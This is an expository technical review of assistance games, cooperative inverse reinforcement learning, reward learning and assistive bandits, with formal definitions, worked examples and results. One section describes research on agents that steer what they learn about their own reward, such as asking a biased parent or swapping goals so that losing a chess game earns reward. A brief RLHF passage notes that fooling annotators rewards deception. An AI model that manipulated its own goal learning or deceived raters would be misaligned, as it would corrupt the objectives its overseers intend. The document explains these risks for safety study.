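# Deep learning for assistance games, 2020 to 2025: training machines to help people whose goals are hidden

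## What is an assistance game, and why is it hard to solve?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of helping. A person and a machine act in the same world and earn the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what earns it. While the job is under way, the machine (called the assistant or, in older papers, the robot) has to work out the goal from what the person does.

An assistant in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks, can watch someone lay the first blocks of a house but cannot see the plan. A row of eight blocks could become the front of a cottage or one side of a barn, and if the assistant puts a window in the wrong wall, the builder has to spend time removing it. But some jobs are safe long before the plan is clear. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) watches the person outline the foundation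 and then digs it out, which takes very little knowledge of the finished house.

### The formal definition

Laidlaw and colleagues define the game by the following parts.

- $S$ is the set of states the world can be in. In the house example, a state records every block and where both players stand.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the assistant (the R stands for "robot").
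- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. One member of it, $\theta$, encodes the person's actual goal: the plan of the house or, in a programming task, the tests that the finished code should pass. Only the human observes $\theta$.
- $p(s_1, \theta)$ is the probability distribution from which the game draws the opening state and the goal, and a transition distribution gives the next state after each pair of actions.
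- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward, which both players receive in full.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy $\pi_H$ gives the probability of each action from the current state and $\theta$. The assistant's policy $\pi_R$ cannot use $\theta$, so it works from the history of states and actions so far. Write $r_t$ for the value of $R$ at step $t$. Together the two policies determine the joint expected return over $T$ steps, which is the discounted sum of these rewards, averaged over all the ways the game could go:

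$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

An optimal pair of policies maximizes $J$. Designers often settle for a best response, which is the assistant policy with the highest $J$ when the human's policy is held fixed. Computing a best response requires a human model, a program that stands in for the person by predicting what they would do.

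The assistant can represent what it has learned about the goal as a belief, which assigns a probability $b(\theta)$ to each possible goal $\theta$. When the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by how likely that action was under that goal, $b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$, and rescales the results to sum to one. The assistant therefore uses the human model $\pi_H$ both to predict the person's next action and to infer the goal from past actions.

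The standard model of a single agent making a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the whole state of the world. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden. Once a designer fixes the human's behaviour, the assistant faces a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is $\theta$.

### Tea or coffee

Suppose someone walks into a kitchen wanting either tea or coffee, and the assistant considers the two equally likely. Serving the right drink gives a reward of 1, and serving the wrong one gives −1. If the assistant serves a drink immediately, its expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

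Suppose the assistant instead watches for one step before serving. Under its human model, a coffee drinker has a 90% chance of walking to the coffee jar and a tea drinker has a 10% chance. If the person goes to the jar, Bayes' rule raises the probability of coffee to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. Serving coffee is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the tea case is symmetric. With a discount factor of 0.9, watching and then serving is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at the start, compared with 0 for guessing immediately.

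After the first clue, the assistant serves rather than looking again. A second look would either confirm the clue or cancel it and bring the odds back to even. Averaged over both cases, the expected value of serving afterwards would still be 0.8, but waiting another step would reduce it to 0.72, compared with 0.8 for serving now.

Boiling water helps with either drink and gives an immediate reward of 1. The assistant can boil water in the same step as it watches the person, so doing both and then serving the likelier drink is worth 1 + 0.72 = 1.72. The reward includes no bonus for patience, gathering information or caution. The assistant waits, watches and does what is useful under every goal because it is maximising an ordinary reward while uncertain what that reward is.

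*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) gives a more general result of this kind for a game in which the person does nothing for a while and then reveals the entire reward function in a single turn. Until then, the assistant's best policy balances expected reward against staying able to pursue a wide range of possible goals later.

### Planning over beliefs

In the kitchen example, the belief is a single number and the game lasts two steps. With a thousand possible goals, the belief is a list of a thousand probabilities. Each sequence of human actions can lead to a different list, and a planner has to work out what to do for every list it might reach.

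A computer can solve an ordinary Markov decision process in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Even after unlimited computation in advance, an efficient program most likely still could not play optimally.

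Assistance is hard to solve exactly even though the only hidden thing is a goal that never changes, and every human action can be evidence about it. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) proved that its version of the problem stays PSPACE-complete even when the world is perfectly predictable, because the person's choices can supply the randomness. In the games used for the proof, however, the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. People who cook or build reveal their goals as they work, so the theorem rules out a method that is fast and exact on every game but leaves open how well approximations do on realistic ones.

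### Predicting the person

The assistant's 90% belief in the kitchen example came from its model of the human. Suppose people actually walk to the coffee jar equally often whatever they want to drink, perhaps because the biscuits are next to it. The assistant's belief still jumps to 90%, but the drink it serves is right only half the time, so the plan is worth 0 instead of 0.72.

If the assistant's model of the person is wrong, the person can be left with no way to correct the assistant. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) work through an example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, where a person and an assistant take turns placing blocks to build one of two possible shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The shape the person wants requires the next block to go beside the stack, while the other shape allows it either beside the stack or on top. The assistant assumes the person builds as if alone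 and picks at random among equally good moves. When the person places a block beside the stack, the assistant gives that move a likelihood of 1 under the right shape and ½ under the wrong one, so a prior belief $b$ in the right shape rises only to $2b/(1+b)$. If $b$ started below one third, the updated belief is still below one half, so the assistant completes the wrong shape, and the person has no move that would prevent it.

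Lazarski and Fisac address this by changing the human model. Their assistant expects the person to choose informative moves, so it can infer the goal from a single block placed beside the stack. They prove that this reasoning solves a restricted class of games exactly and with little computation, but they still describe optimal play in general assistance games as intractable.

Better models of people also make planning slower. A planner estimates the value of an action by simulating what follows, including how the person responds. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which models people with biased beliefs, lists the need to simulate the person's detailed mental dynamics in each possible future as one of the main reasons good assistance takes so much computation.

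### Early solutions and their limits

Fern and colleagues, who published a first version of their model in 2007, called the problem a hidden-goal Markov decision process. They named the same two obstacles, the lack of a model of the person and the amount of computation required, and avoided the second by using short-sighted rules instead of exact planning. In one of their tests, twelve computer science students moved through a 49-square grid, a game with 245 states, to fetch things such as wood or gold, while the assistant tried to open the right door ahead of them. The assistant cut the students' actions by a little over half. Opening doors at random would have cut them by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut them by 78%.

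A second test used a simulated kitchen with eight recipes. A cautious assistant, which waited until one recipe was clearly the most likely, saved the students 54% of their actions, while a less cautious one saved 64%. As in the tea example, waiting helps only up to a point. The largest problem was a file system with 226 folders and a simulated user, where the assistant reduced the average number of clicks per file to 1.23, compared with 1.37 for an existing predictor.

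In Fern's model the person is part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a second player, who can choose to teach the robot. In its example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person acting alone would make two staples. The robot would then infer that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person gives up 0.02 and makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), while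 a person acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

The general problem of two players who know different things is even harder than a POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this game nonetheless reduces to a single-agent POMDP with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, because the goal is the only private information, but they warned that the reduced problem could still be very hard. They solved the office-supplies game exhaustively and used an approximation for a robot navigating a small grid, with rewards built from 3 or 10 features. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell treats cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as the base case of a wider family of assistance games, though many later papers use the two names for the same thing.

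The reduced POMDP is hard to solve because it has so many actions. Each action specifies the robot's move and what the person would do under every possible goal, so there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$ of them. With three moves for each player and six goals, that makes 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed the exponential factor. An exact solver works backwards from the end of the game, so when it evaluates a plan it already has the robot's reply to every human move. It can therefore calculate the person's best move under each goal directly instead of trying every combination, which leaves $|A^R|$ actions, or three in this example.

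Malik and colleagues compared the two solvers on a cooking game with two ingredients. With three recipes, the standard method took 394 seconds and theirs took 0.11. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. One of the games they solved had about 10¹⁰ states. But the games had very few possible goals, and the best results depended on the person teaching the robot. When the simulated person ignored the robot's need to learn, the pair made the right dish about 70% of the time if the person was otherwise rational and about 40% if not. When the person taught the robot, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time.

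According to Laidlaw and colleagues, most earlier work on assistance games involved around ten or fewer possible goals. Their Minecraft game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰, so they used AssistanceZero, a method that plans with the help of a neural network.

### Reward learning and RLHF

The usual alternative to playing the game is reward learning, which estimates a reward function from human feedback and then trains an agent to maximise it. An early form, inverse reinforcement learning, reverses planning by starting from observed behaviour and looking for the reward function that would explain it. It usually assumes that the person acts close to optimally and takes no account of being watched. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell pointed out that in the naive version, a robot that learns from someone's morning routine and copies the reward will try to drink the coffee itself. The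 robot should instead be rewarded when the person gets coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the procedure as a two-phase game in which the robot first learns about $\theta$ and then acts alone. Because it receives no further evidence while acting, the best it can do is maximise reward for the average $\theta$ under its belief.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies reward learning to general AI assistants such as chatbots. Developers train a model on a large body of data, then fine-tune it on examples of good responses. Annotators then judge the model's outputs, for instance by choosing the better of two answers. Developers fit a reward function to those judgments and train the model further to produce outputs that score well. The annotators rate outputs from outside the task, whereas the person in an assistance game acts within it. Laidlaw and colleagues object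 that annotators can be fooled, which rewards deception, and that rating one response at a time discourages a model from asking what the user meant. Lazarski and Fisac add that approval of an output tends to leave out its later consequences. In an assistance game the reward depends on $\theta$ rather than on anyone's rating, but the assistant can still learn about $\theta$ only from the person's behaviour, interpreted through a human model.

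## What can an assistant do that an agent with a learned reward cannot?

Reward learning and assistance can draw on the same human feedback and the same set of possible goals, but they differ in when the learning happens. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) centers on this difference. As Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, explained on the podcast TalkRL, a reward learner has two separate modules. One estimates what the person wants, and the other acts on that estimate. An assistant does both with a single policy, so it can make plans that depend on information it will only get later. Shah credited the assistance model to Fern and colleagues and to the work on CIRL, and said the paper was meant to explain why he preferred it.

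The comparison is about how a system behaves once it is running, not how developers trained it. Shah pointed out that they can use human feedback to train a system that behaves like either an assistant or a reward learner. RLHF therefore doesn't belong to either side by definition, and Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, even call it an algorithm for solving assistance games. A chatbot trained with RLHF usually doesn't use a reward model while it talks to a user. It answers from the conversation so far and can ask a question first. Whether its training encourages it to ask is disputed.

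### The two formalisms

In reward learning, feedback comes from outside the world in which the agent will act. The learner puts questions $q_1, \dots, q_k$ to a person, receives answers $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and updates its belief:

$$b_k(\theta) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{k} \pi_H(c_i \mid q_i, \theta)$$

A question can be anything a person can respond to, from a choice between two videos to a request for a demonstration. The learner then hands $b_k$ to a planner. While the planner's policy runs, the goal affects the reward but nothing that the agent sees, so the planner can replace all the possible rewards with their average:

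$$\bar{r}(s,a) = \sum_{\theta} b_k(\theta)\, r(s,a;\theta)$$

What remains is an ordinary Markov decision process, and the belief never changes again.

Inverse reinforcement learning follows this pattern, and usually a person demonstrates the whole task by operating the robot remotely. The robot can stay uncertain about the reward, and a cautious designer can make it maximise the worst case or the fifth percentile instead of the average. But even with these changes, the robot can't plan for what it could learn later about the reward.

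In an assistance game, the person is part of the environment, and questions and answers are actions. A single action by the assistant can therefore gather information, advance the job, or both. The assistant never observes the reward, because the reward would reveal $\theta$.

### Fixing the person's behaviour

Shah and colleagues proved that finding a best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a POMDP with a single agent, which Laidlaw and colleagues later named the assistance POMDP. The construction moves the person into the machinery of the world. The hidden state contains $\theta$ as well as the visible state $s$, and it also records the person's latest action $a$, which the assistant observes. When the assistant plays $a^R$, the next state follows the distribution

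$$P(s', \theta', a \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \mathbb{1}[\theta' = \theta]\;\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)\; p(s' \mid s, a, a^R)$$

The first factor keeps the goal constant, the second draws the person's action from the human model, and the third updates the state of the world. The reward is the shared reward $R(s, a, a^R; \theta)$, averaged over the person's possible actions. Every assistant policy then produces the same histories with the same probabilities as in the original game. Its expected return $J$ is therefore also the same, so the two problems have the same best policy.

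The POMDP that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived has far more actions, because it optimises the person's behaviour along with the robot's. Fixing the person's behaviour leaves only the robot's actions. The drawback is that the assistant adapts to the person while the person's rule for choosing actions stays as the designer wrote it, so the person teaches only if the human model already includes teaching. The formula above also assumes that the person considers only the current state and the goal. To model someone who gets tired of being questioned, the designer would have to add a memory of earlier questions to the hidden state.

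### When the two coincide

Reward learning is a restricted case of assistance. Shah and colleagues proved it equivalent to what they call two-phase communicative assistance. "Communicative" means the person's actions carry information without changing the world. "Two-phase" means all communication comes before the assistant starts to act, so it can't ask anything after that.

To see why, note that any reward learning problem can be written as a game. In the first $k$ steps, the assistant asks questions and the person answers, while the state of the world stays fixed and there is no reward. In the remaining steps, the assistant does the task and the person stays silent. Nothing the assistant observes in these steps depends on $\theta$, so its belief stays at $b_k$ and its best course is to maximise $\bar{r}$, just as the planner does. Discounting multiplies every return by $\gamma^k$, which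 doesn't affect which actions are best. Conversely, splitting any game of this kind at the end of its first phase gives a reward learning problem with the same solutions.

Outside these two conditions, the assistant has policies with no counterpart in reward learning. Shah's examples all come from there.

### Preparing before the answer arrives

A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and cannot be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the crust is the same for all three. An assistant makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and puts it in.

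Suppose the right pie earns 1 and the wrong one −1, the three flavours are equally likely, and the discount factor is 0.9. The crust takes two steps, asking and filling take one step each, and Alice gets home after the second step. The assistant makes the crust while she is out, then asks her and adds the filling, so the right pie arrives on the fourth step and is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. A reward learner that must settle its estimate at the start bakes nothing and earns 0, because the average reward for every pie is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. If it instead waits until Alice is home and asks her before starting the crust, the pie arrives on the sixth step and is worth about 0.59.

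The reward learner's planner values a crust only as a step towards one of three pies, none of which is worth making given its current information. Making the crust is worthwhile only if the planner accounts for what it may learn before it has to choose a filling.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, which uses Shah's framework, makes this exact for the case in which the person reveals the whole reward function at a random moment. If the chance of hearing it is $p$ at every step, then until the news arrives the best policy is the one that maximises

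$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)]$$

with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the most the assistant could earn from state $s$ if it knew that the reward was $R$. A kitchen with a finished crust scores well on the second term because it is a good place to be for any flavour. As $p$ shrinks towards zero, the second term vanishes and the assistant does what the reward learner does, which is to maximise the average reward.

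The formula also removes the computational problem by turning this POMDP into an ordinary Markov decision process. This is possible because the assistant cannot ask for the news or otherwise influence when it comes.

### Asking only what matters

A reward learner that asks questions to pin down $\theta$ has no incentive to ask only useful ones. Shah's household robot first asks what time its owner likes dinner, then what colour the house should be if the owner ever painted it, and where the owner would hide if aliens landed. All three answers are informative about the reward function. To recognise that the last two are unlikely to matter, the robot has to predict what it will be doing and what will happen, and the knowledge it needs for that is in the planning module.

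*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) closed part of this gap with a reward learner that chooses its questions by comparing plans. It samples reward functions from its current belief, finds a good policy for each, and picks the two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ whose difference in return, $G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)$, is most uncertain. It then asks the question whose answer is expected to reveal most about that difference. In one example, a robot has four moves to collect food in a small grid and can ask the person to rate each of four items. Both plausible routes pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so it asks only about the apple and the corn. A learner that tries to know the whole reward equally well would ask about all four. In larger tests, including a driving task and simulated robots, the method matched or beat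 earlier ones with significantly fewer questions.

A separate learning phase can leave out questions that no sensible plan depends on, but it cannot postpone a question until events make it relevant. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the washing machine breaks this year, and the robot would then have to choose between repairing and replacing it. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the owner is equally likely to prefer either, and a question annoys the owner by 0.2. Asking in advance gains 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 on average, which is less than the annoyance, so a sensible reward learner does not ask, and it guesses if the machine breaks. An assistant asks only after the breakdown and gains 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.03 on average. A household has many things that might go wrong, and over a hundred like this one the assistant asks about ten questions and gains 3 on average, while the reward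 learner asks none and gains nothing.

### Learning while the person works

An assistant can also learn without asking questions. In Shah's kitchen example, the robot first puts the dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is useful whatever the person has in mind. When it sees the person collecting ingredients for a pie, it fetches a mixing bowl and an egg beater. A reward learner could watch someone bake from start to finish and help the next time, whereas the assistant can help during the same bake, provided it knows enough about kitchens and what people tend to want.

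This case breaks both conditions of the equivalence theorem. The person's actions change the world by putting ingredients on the counter, and those actions keep providing evidence after the robot starts to act. Laidlaw and colleagues raise a related complaint about autocomplete tools such as GitHub Copilot, which predict what the programmer would type next. A collaborator should complement the person's work, and predicting the person's next move does not by itself achieve that.

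A small experiment in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) shows the risk of fixing a belief about a person's goals too early. The assistant watches a person act in a puzzle with locked doors, reads an instruction, infers the likely goals, and then helps without updating that belief. In the one such puzzle where the inference was wrong, choosing the best action on average under the belief failed. Pursuing a goal drawn at random from the belief sometimes worked, because the draw was occasionally the true goal. An assistant that kept updating could have used the person's later moves to correct its belief, though one puzzle is not enough to tell how often that would suffice.

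### Can an agent that learns its goal steer what it learns?

Merging learning with acting also carries a risk that a separate learning phase avoids. If an agent's actions affect what it learns about its own reward, the agent may prefer to learn a reward that is easy to earn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker would earn the child a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1, and whichever career the parent names becomes the child's goal. If the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", a reward-maximising child asks the mother, and so chooses its goal without learning anything.

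The problem remains even if the agent cannot shift the outcome on average. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals but not the sides, so that it aims for its opponent to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent makes the swap because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

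Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable when the reward depends only on which environment $\mu$ the agent is in, so that a history $h$ matters only as evidence about $\mu$:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

An assistance game meets this condition by construction. Nature draws $\theta$ before the first move, $\theta$ never changes, and the belief follows Bayes' rule. If the child's choice is modeled as an assistance game, there is a fact about which career suits them. If the mother would say "banker" whatever the truth is, her answer does not change the assistant's belief, so there is no point in asking her. More generally, the assistant's expected future belief equals its present belief whatever it plans to do, so it expects no gain from trying to push the belief in a convenient direction.

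The protection covers the assistant's motives, but the assistant can still be wrong. If its human model wrongly treats the mother's answer as informative, its belief shifts sharply to "banker" and it serves the wrong goal while trying to help. The protection also requires a fixed $\theta$ to discover. An assistant that could change what the person wants would be in the same position as Armstrong's child.

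### What merging costs

The paper gives a mathematical formulation and examines whether people would want the behaviour that is optimal under it. Shah acknowledged on TalkRL that the argument leaves out how to compute that behaviour, which takes planning over beliefs. He said that algorithms for optimising the formulation directly still had to be developed, and he did not plan to do that work himself.

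Part of the difficulty is computing the value of information. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that sees its reward only when it accepts a penalty. Even in a multi-armed bandit, where the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs, the paper describes the long-term value of reward information as intractable to compute and uses heuristics instead. A bandit involves no navigation or cooking, so the difficulty comes from valuing the information itself.

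The problem gets harder if the designer gives up the fixed human policy and looks for the best pair of policies in a world that each player sees only partly. Shah's definition allows for such worlds, but the 2020 paper did not explore them. Emmons and colleagues point out that finding the best pair is then NEXP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first learning algorithms with proofs of efficiency for repeated games in which the person sees a hidden state of the world and the assistant sees only the person's actions. They measure success by how far the pair falls short of the best joint policy chosen with hindsight.

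### Can a reward learner catch up by alternating?

People often suggested to Shah and his co-authors that an agent could compromise by alternating ten steps of learning with ten of acting. The paper calls this interactive reward learning and argues that it does not work, because the learning and acting modules still plan separately.

The objection is stronger for some behaviours than for others. Alternation reproduces much of the kitchen example. If the learning steps are frequent enough and include watching the person cook, the robot will see the ingredients and fetch the bowl. But alternation does not reproduce the pie crust example. During its acting steps the planner treats its current belief as final, even when a learning phase is about to begin, so it judges every pie too risky and does not start the crust. If a wrong pie did no harm, the planner would make the crust but then guess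 the filling instead of waiting for Alice. The robot also asks questions on a fixed schedule, so some come too early to matter and others too late.

A small change to the planner goes further: it can score each action as though the true goal will become known one step later, an approximation POMDP researchers call QMDP. In the pie example, the robot then makes the crust immediately, since that is the right start under every goal. Once the crust is ready, guessing a filling is worth −1/3, while waiting a step and then filling correctly appears to be worth 0.9. Asking Alice also appears to be worth 0.9, because the planner assumes the answer will arrive whether or not the robot asks. If asking carried any penalty, the robot would wait forever.

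Lazarski and Fisac extend this approximation to two players. Their planner treats the current step as a game under uncertainty and assumes the robot will know the goal afterward. They call this assumption optimistic in general but show that it is exact under fairly mild conditions, when the person's next move is enough to tell the goals apart. So when people reveal their goals as they work, an assistant can get most of the benefit without planning over every future belief.

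Whether an assistant is worth using over an agent with a learned reward also depends on how much effort the user spends on feedback. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* treats a person's attention as part of the problem, while many comparisons leave it out. In an experiment from *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), a system learned a simulated user's reward by inverse reinforcement learning from 30 interactions and then took over the task. At first it gathered reward faster than an assistant that worked with the user from the start, but this comparison left out the actions the user had spent on demonstrations. A separate learning phase loses little when someone will repeat a task a thousand times, because 30 demonstrations are a small share of the work, but someone who will build a house only once would have to do the whole job to demonstrate it.

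## Can a machine help people who are still learning what they like?

Demonstrating a whole job takes effort and requires the person to know how the result should turn out. Every assistance game described so far also assumes this knowledge, because the human observes $\theta$ before the first move. But someone who has never had an open kitchen may not know whether they like one until they have cooked in it.

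*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how to help a person who discovers their preferences only by trying things. The paper's example is a robot that helps someone organise a desk. If the robot assumes that the person likes every layout they choose, it will infer the wrong preferences, because some of those layouts are experiments. A robot that allows for this could also propose a layout that the person would never have tried on their own but that is better for their posture.

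### The assistive bandit

Chan and colleagues model this as a multi-armed bandit with $N$ options, or arms (the name comes from slot machines). Arm $k$ pays a random reward with mean $\mu_k$, so each pull both earns the player a reward and provides information about that mean. Regret measures what the player loses by not choosing the best arm every time. If $\mu^*$ is the mean of the best arm and $a_t$ is the arm pulled in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

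$$\bar{R}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$$

Suppose a diner has a 70% chance of a good meal at one restaurant and a 50% chance at another. Ten visits to the worse one add 2 to the diner's regret, the expected number of good meals lost by not always choosing the better one. A player is consistent if the average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, $T$, grows. Even the best players' total regret grows with the logarithm of $T$, because they can never completely stop checking the other options.

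In the assistive version, each round has three steps.

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and what they paid.
2. The assistant sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant pulled and how much it paid. The assistant never sees the payoff.

The preferences $\theta$ here are the payoff rates of the arms. They stay fixed, and only the person's knowledge of them changes, so the human policy depends on past payoffs instead of on $\theta$. If that policy is fixed, the assistant still faces a POMDP, but the hidden state now includes the person's experience as well as $\theta$. The assistant has to reason about what the person currently believes and whether those beliefs are right.

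In the repeated games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, by contrast, the human always knows the current goal, though it can change from round to round. Their assistant, unlike Chan's, also sees the shared reward after each round.

### When the pair finds the best arm

Chan and colleagues first consider a noisy expert, a person who knows the best arm but sometimes suggests another by mistake. An assistant can help by pulling whichever arm the person has suggested most often. If the person suggests arm $i$ with probability $f_i$ and the best arm with probability $f^*$, the expected regret never exceeds

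$$\sum_{i \neq *} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{(\sqrt{f^*} - \sqrt{f_i})^2}$$

however long the game lasts. The proof bounds the chance that a worse arm is still ahead in the count after $t$ rounds. This chance falls exponentially, so its sum over all rounds is finite. With four arms, a person who suggests the best one 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time would cause at most about 11 wrong pulls in total. Helping a noisy expert is therefore easier than playing a bandit alone, where regret grows forever.

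A learner can be wrong about which arm is best, so the assistant can't find it just by counting suggestions. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant can still make the pair consistent if the learner suggests the arm with the best record so far more often than any other. The assistant tries each arm on scheduled rounds, such as rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on for one of them, so that it tries every arm infinitely often but on a shrinking share of rounds. In all other rounds it pulls the arm the person has suggested most often. As the trials accumulate, the person's records approach the true means, they come to favour the best arm, and the assistant pulls it. The assistant makes up for a person who explores too little and filters out their random slips, without ever seeing a payoff. The theorem covers only the long run, so it guarantees nothing for a game of, say, fifty rounds.

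### Treating a learner as a noisy expert

Suppose a diner knows that a familiar restaurant is good half the time, and tries a new one that is actually good 70% of the time. There is a 30% chance that the first meal there is bad. If it is, a greedy diner, who always suggests the option with the best record so far, goes back to suggesting the familiar restaurant. The assistant treats the diner as a noisy expert, so it chooses the restaurant the diner has suggested most often and breaks ties by the latest suggestion. It therefore chooses the familiar restaurant too. The diner's opinion of the new restaurant can't change without another visit, and each further suggestion of the familiar one adds to the assistant's count for it. The pair never goes back to the new restaurant, and so has on average 0.2 fewer good meals per visit than it would there.

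Chan and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that the pair can be inconsistent. With positive probability, both players settle on the known option in the same round, and once they do, they never leave it.

A greedy learner could get stuck in the same way without help, so here the assistant only fails to help the diner. It can make things worse for a diner who suggests a random restaurant one time in ten. Alone, that diner would keep going back to the new place and eventually learn that it is better. The assistant treats the random suggestions as mistakes and usually overrides them, so the diner never gets the meals that would change their mind. An assistant that used scheduled trials would help either diner.

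### A worse player can be a better partner

A simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift repeats the last arm if it gave a reward and otherwise switches to another at random. On its own it is inconsistent, because the player leaves even the best arm whenever it gives no reward. With two arms that give rewards 70% and 50% of the time, the player spends three-eighths of rounds on the worse one in the long run.

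With an assistant, the same strategy can match the best possible play. Suppose each pull pays either 1 or 0 and the assistant has just pulled arm 2. The person suggests arm 2 again if it paid 1 and a different arm if it paid 0. The assistant can therefore infer every payoff and run the optimal bandit strategy. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair's regret then equals the optimal regret for an ordinary bandit.

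This depends on the assistant doing all the pulling, so that the person's suggestions serve only as signals. It also requires the person to keep following the rule while the assistant ignores many of their suggestions, which a real person might not do.

Chan and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any pair can do. If the assistant pulls the wrong arm at time $t$ with probability at most $f(t)$, then the person's suggestions up to that point must contain at least

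$$(1 - f(t)) \log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which arm is best. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the chance of guessing a hidden value correctly to the information available about it. The same minimum applies to the information that the suggestions carry about the payoffs the person has seen. So a person who learns quickly but whose suggestions reveal little can hold back even a perfect assistant. The bound is weak when there are few options. With four arms and an error rate of 5% it requires 0.9 bits, and with two arms it requires nothing. With a thousand arms it requires about 8.5 bits.

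### Training assistants for simulated learners

Chan and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of what it has seen, to act as the assistant. In each round the network received the last arm pulled and the person's new suggestion, and it produced a probability of pulling each arm. Using a network avoided calculating the assistant's beliefs about the person's beliefs. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that learns by trial and error without planning ahead. Training took place in simulation, where the program could score each game with the true payoffs, which the network never received as input. Each assistant trained on 100 batches of 5,000 games.

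Every game had four arms and fifty rounds, and the chance that each arm paid 1 came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A player who knew the best arm would earn 40 on average. The simulated people followed five learning strategies:

- ε-greedy suggests the arm with the best record 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise.
- Win-stay-lose-shift works as described above.
- Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff rate for each arm from the player's current beliefs and suggests the arm with the highest.
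- Upper credible limit gives extra credit to arms the player knows little about and adds noise. Researchers have used it as a model of how people play bandits.
- The Gittins index is the optimal strategy for an endless game in which later rewards count for less.

Chan and colleagues measured regret over 100,000 games in each condition. The table gives the change in total reward compared with the same player unassisted.

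| Simulated learner | Assistant trained for this learner | Assistant trained for a noisy expert | Assistant trained for ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

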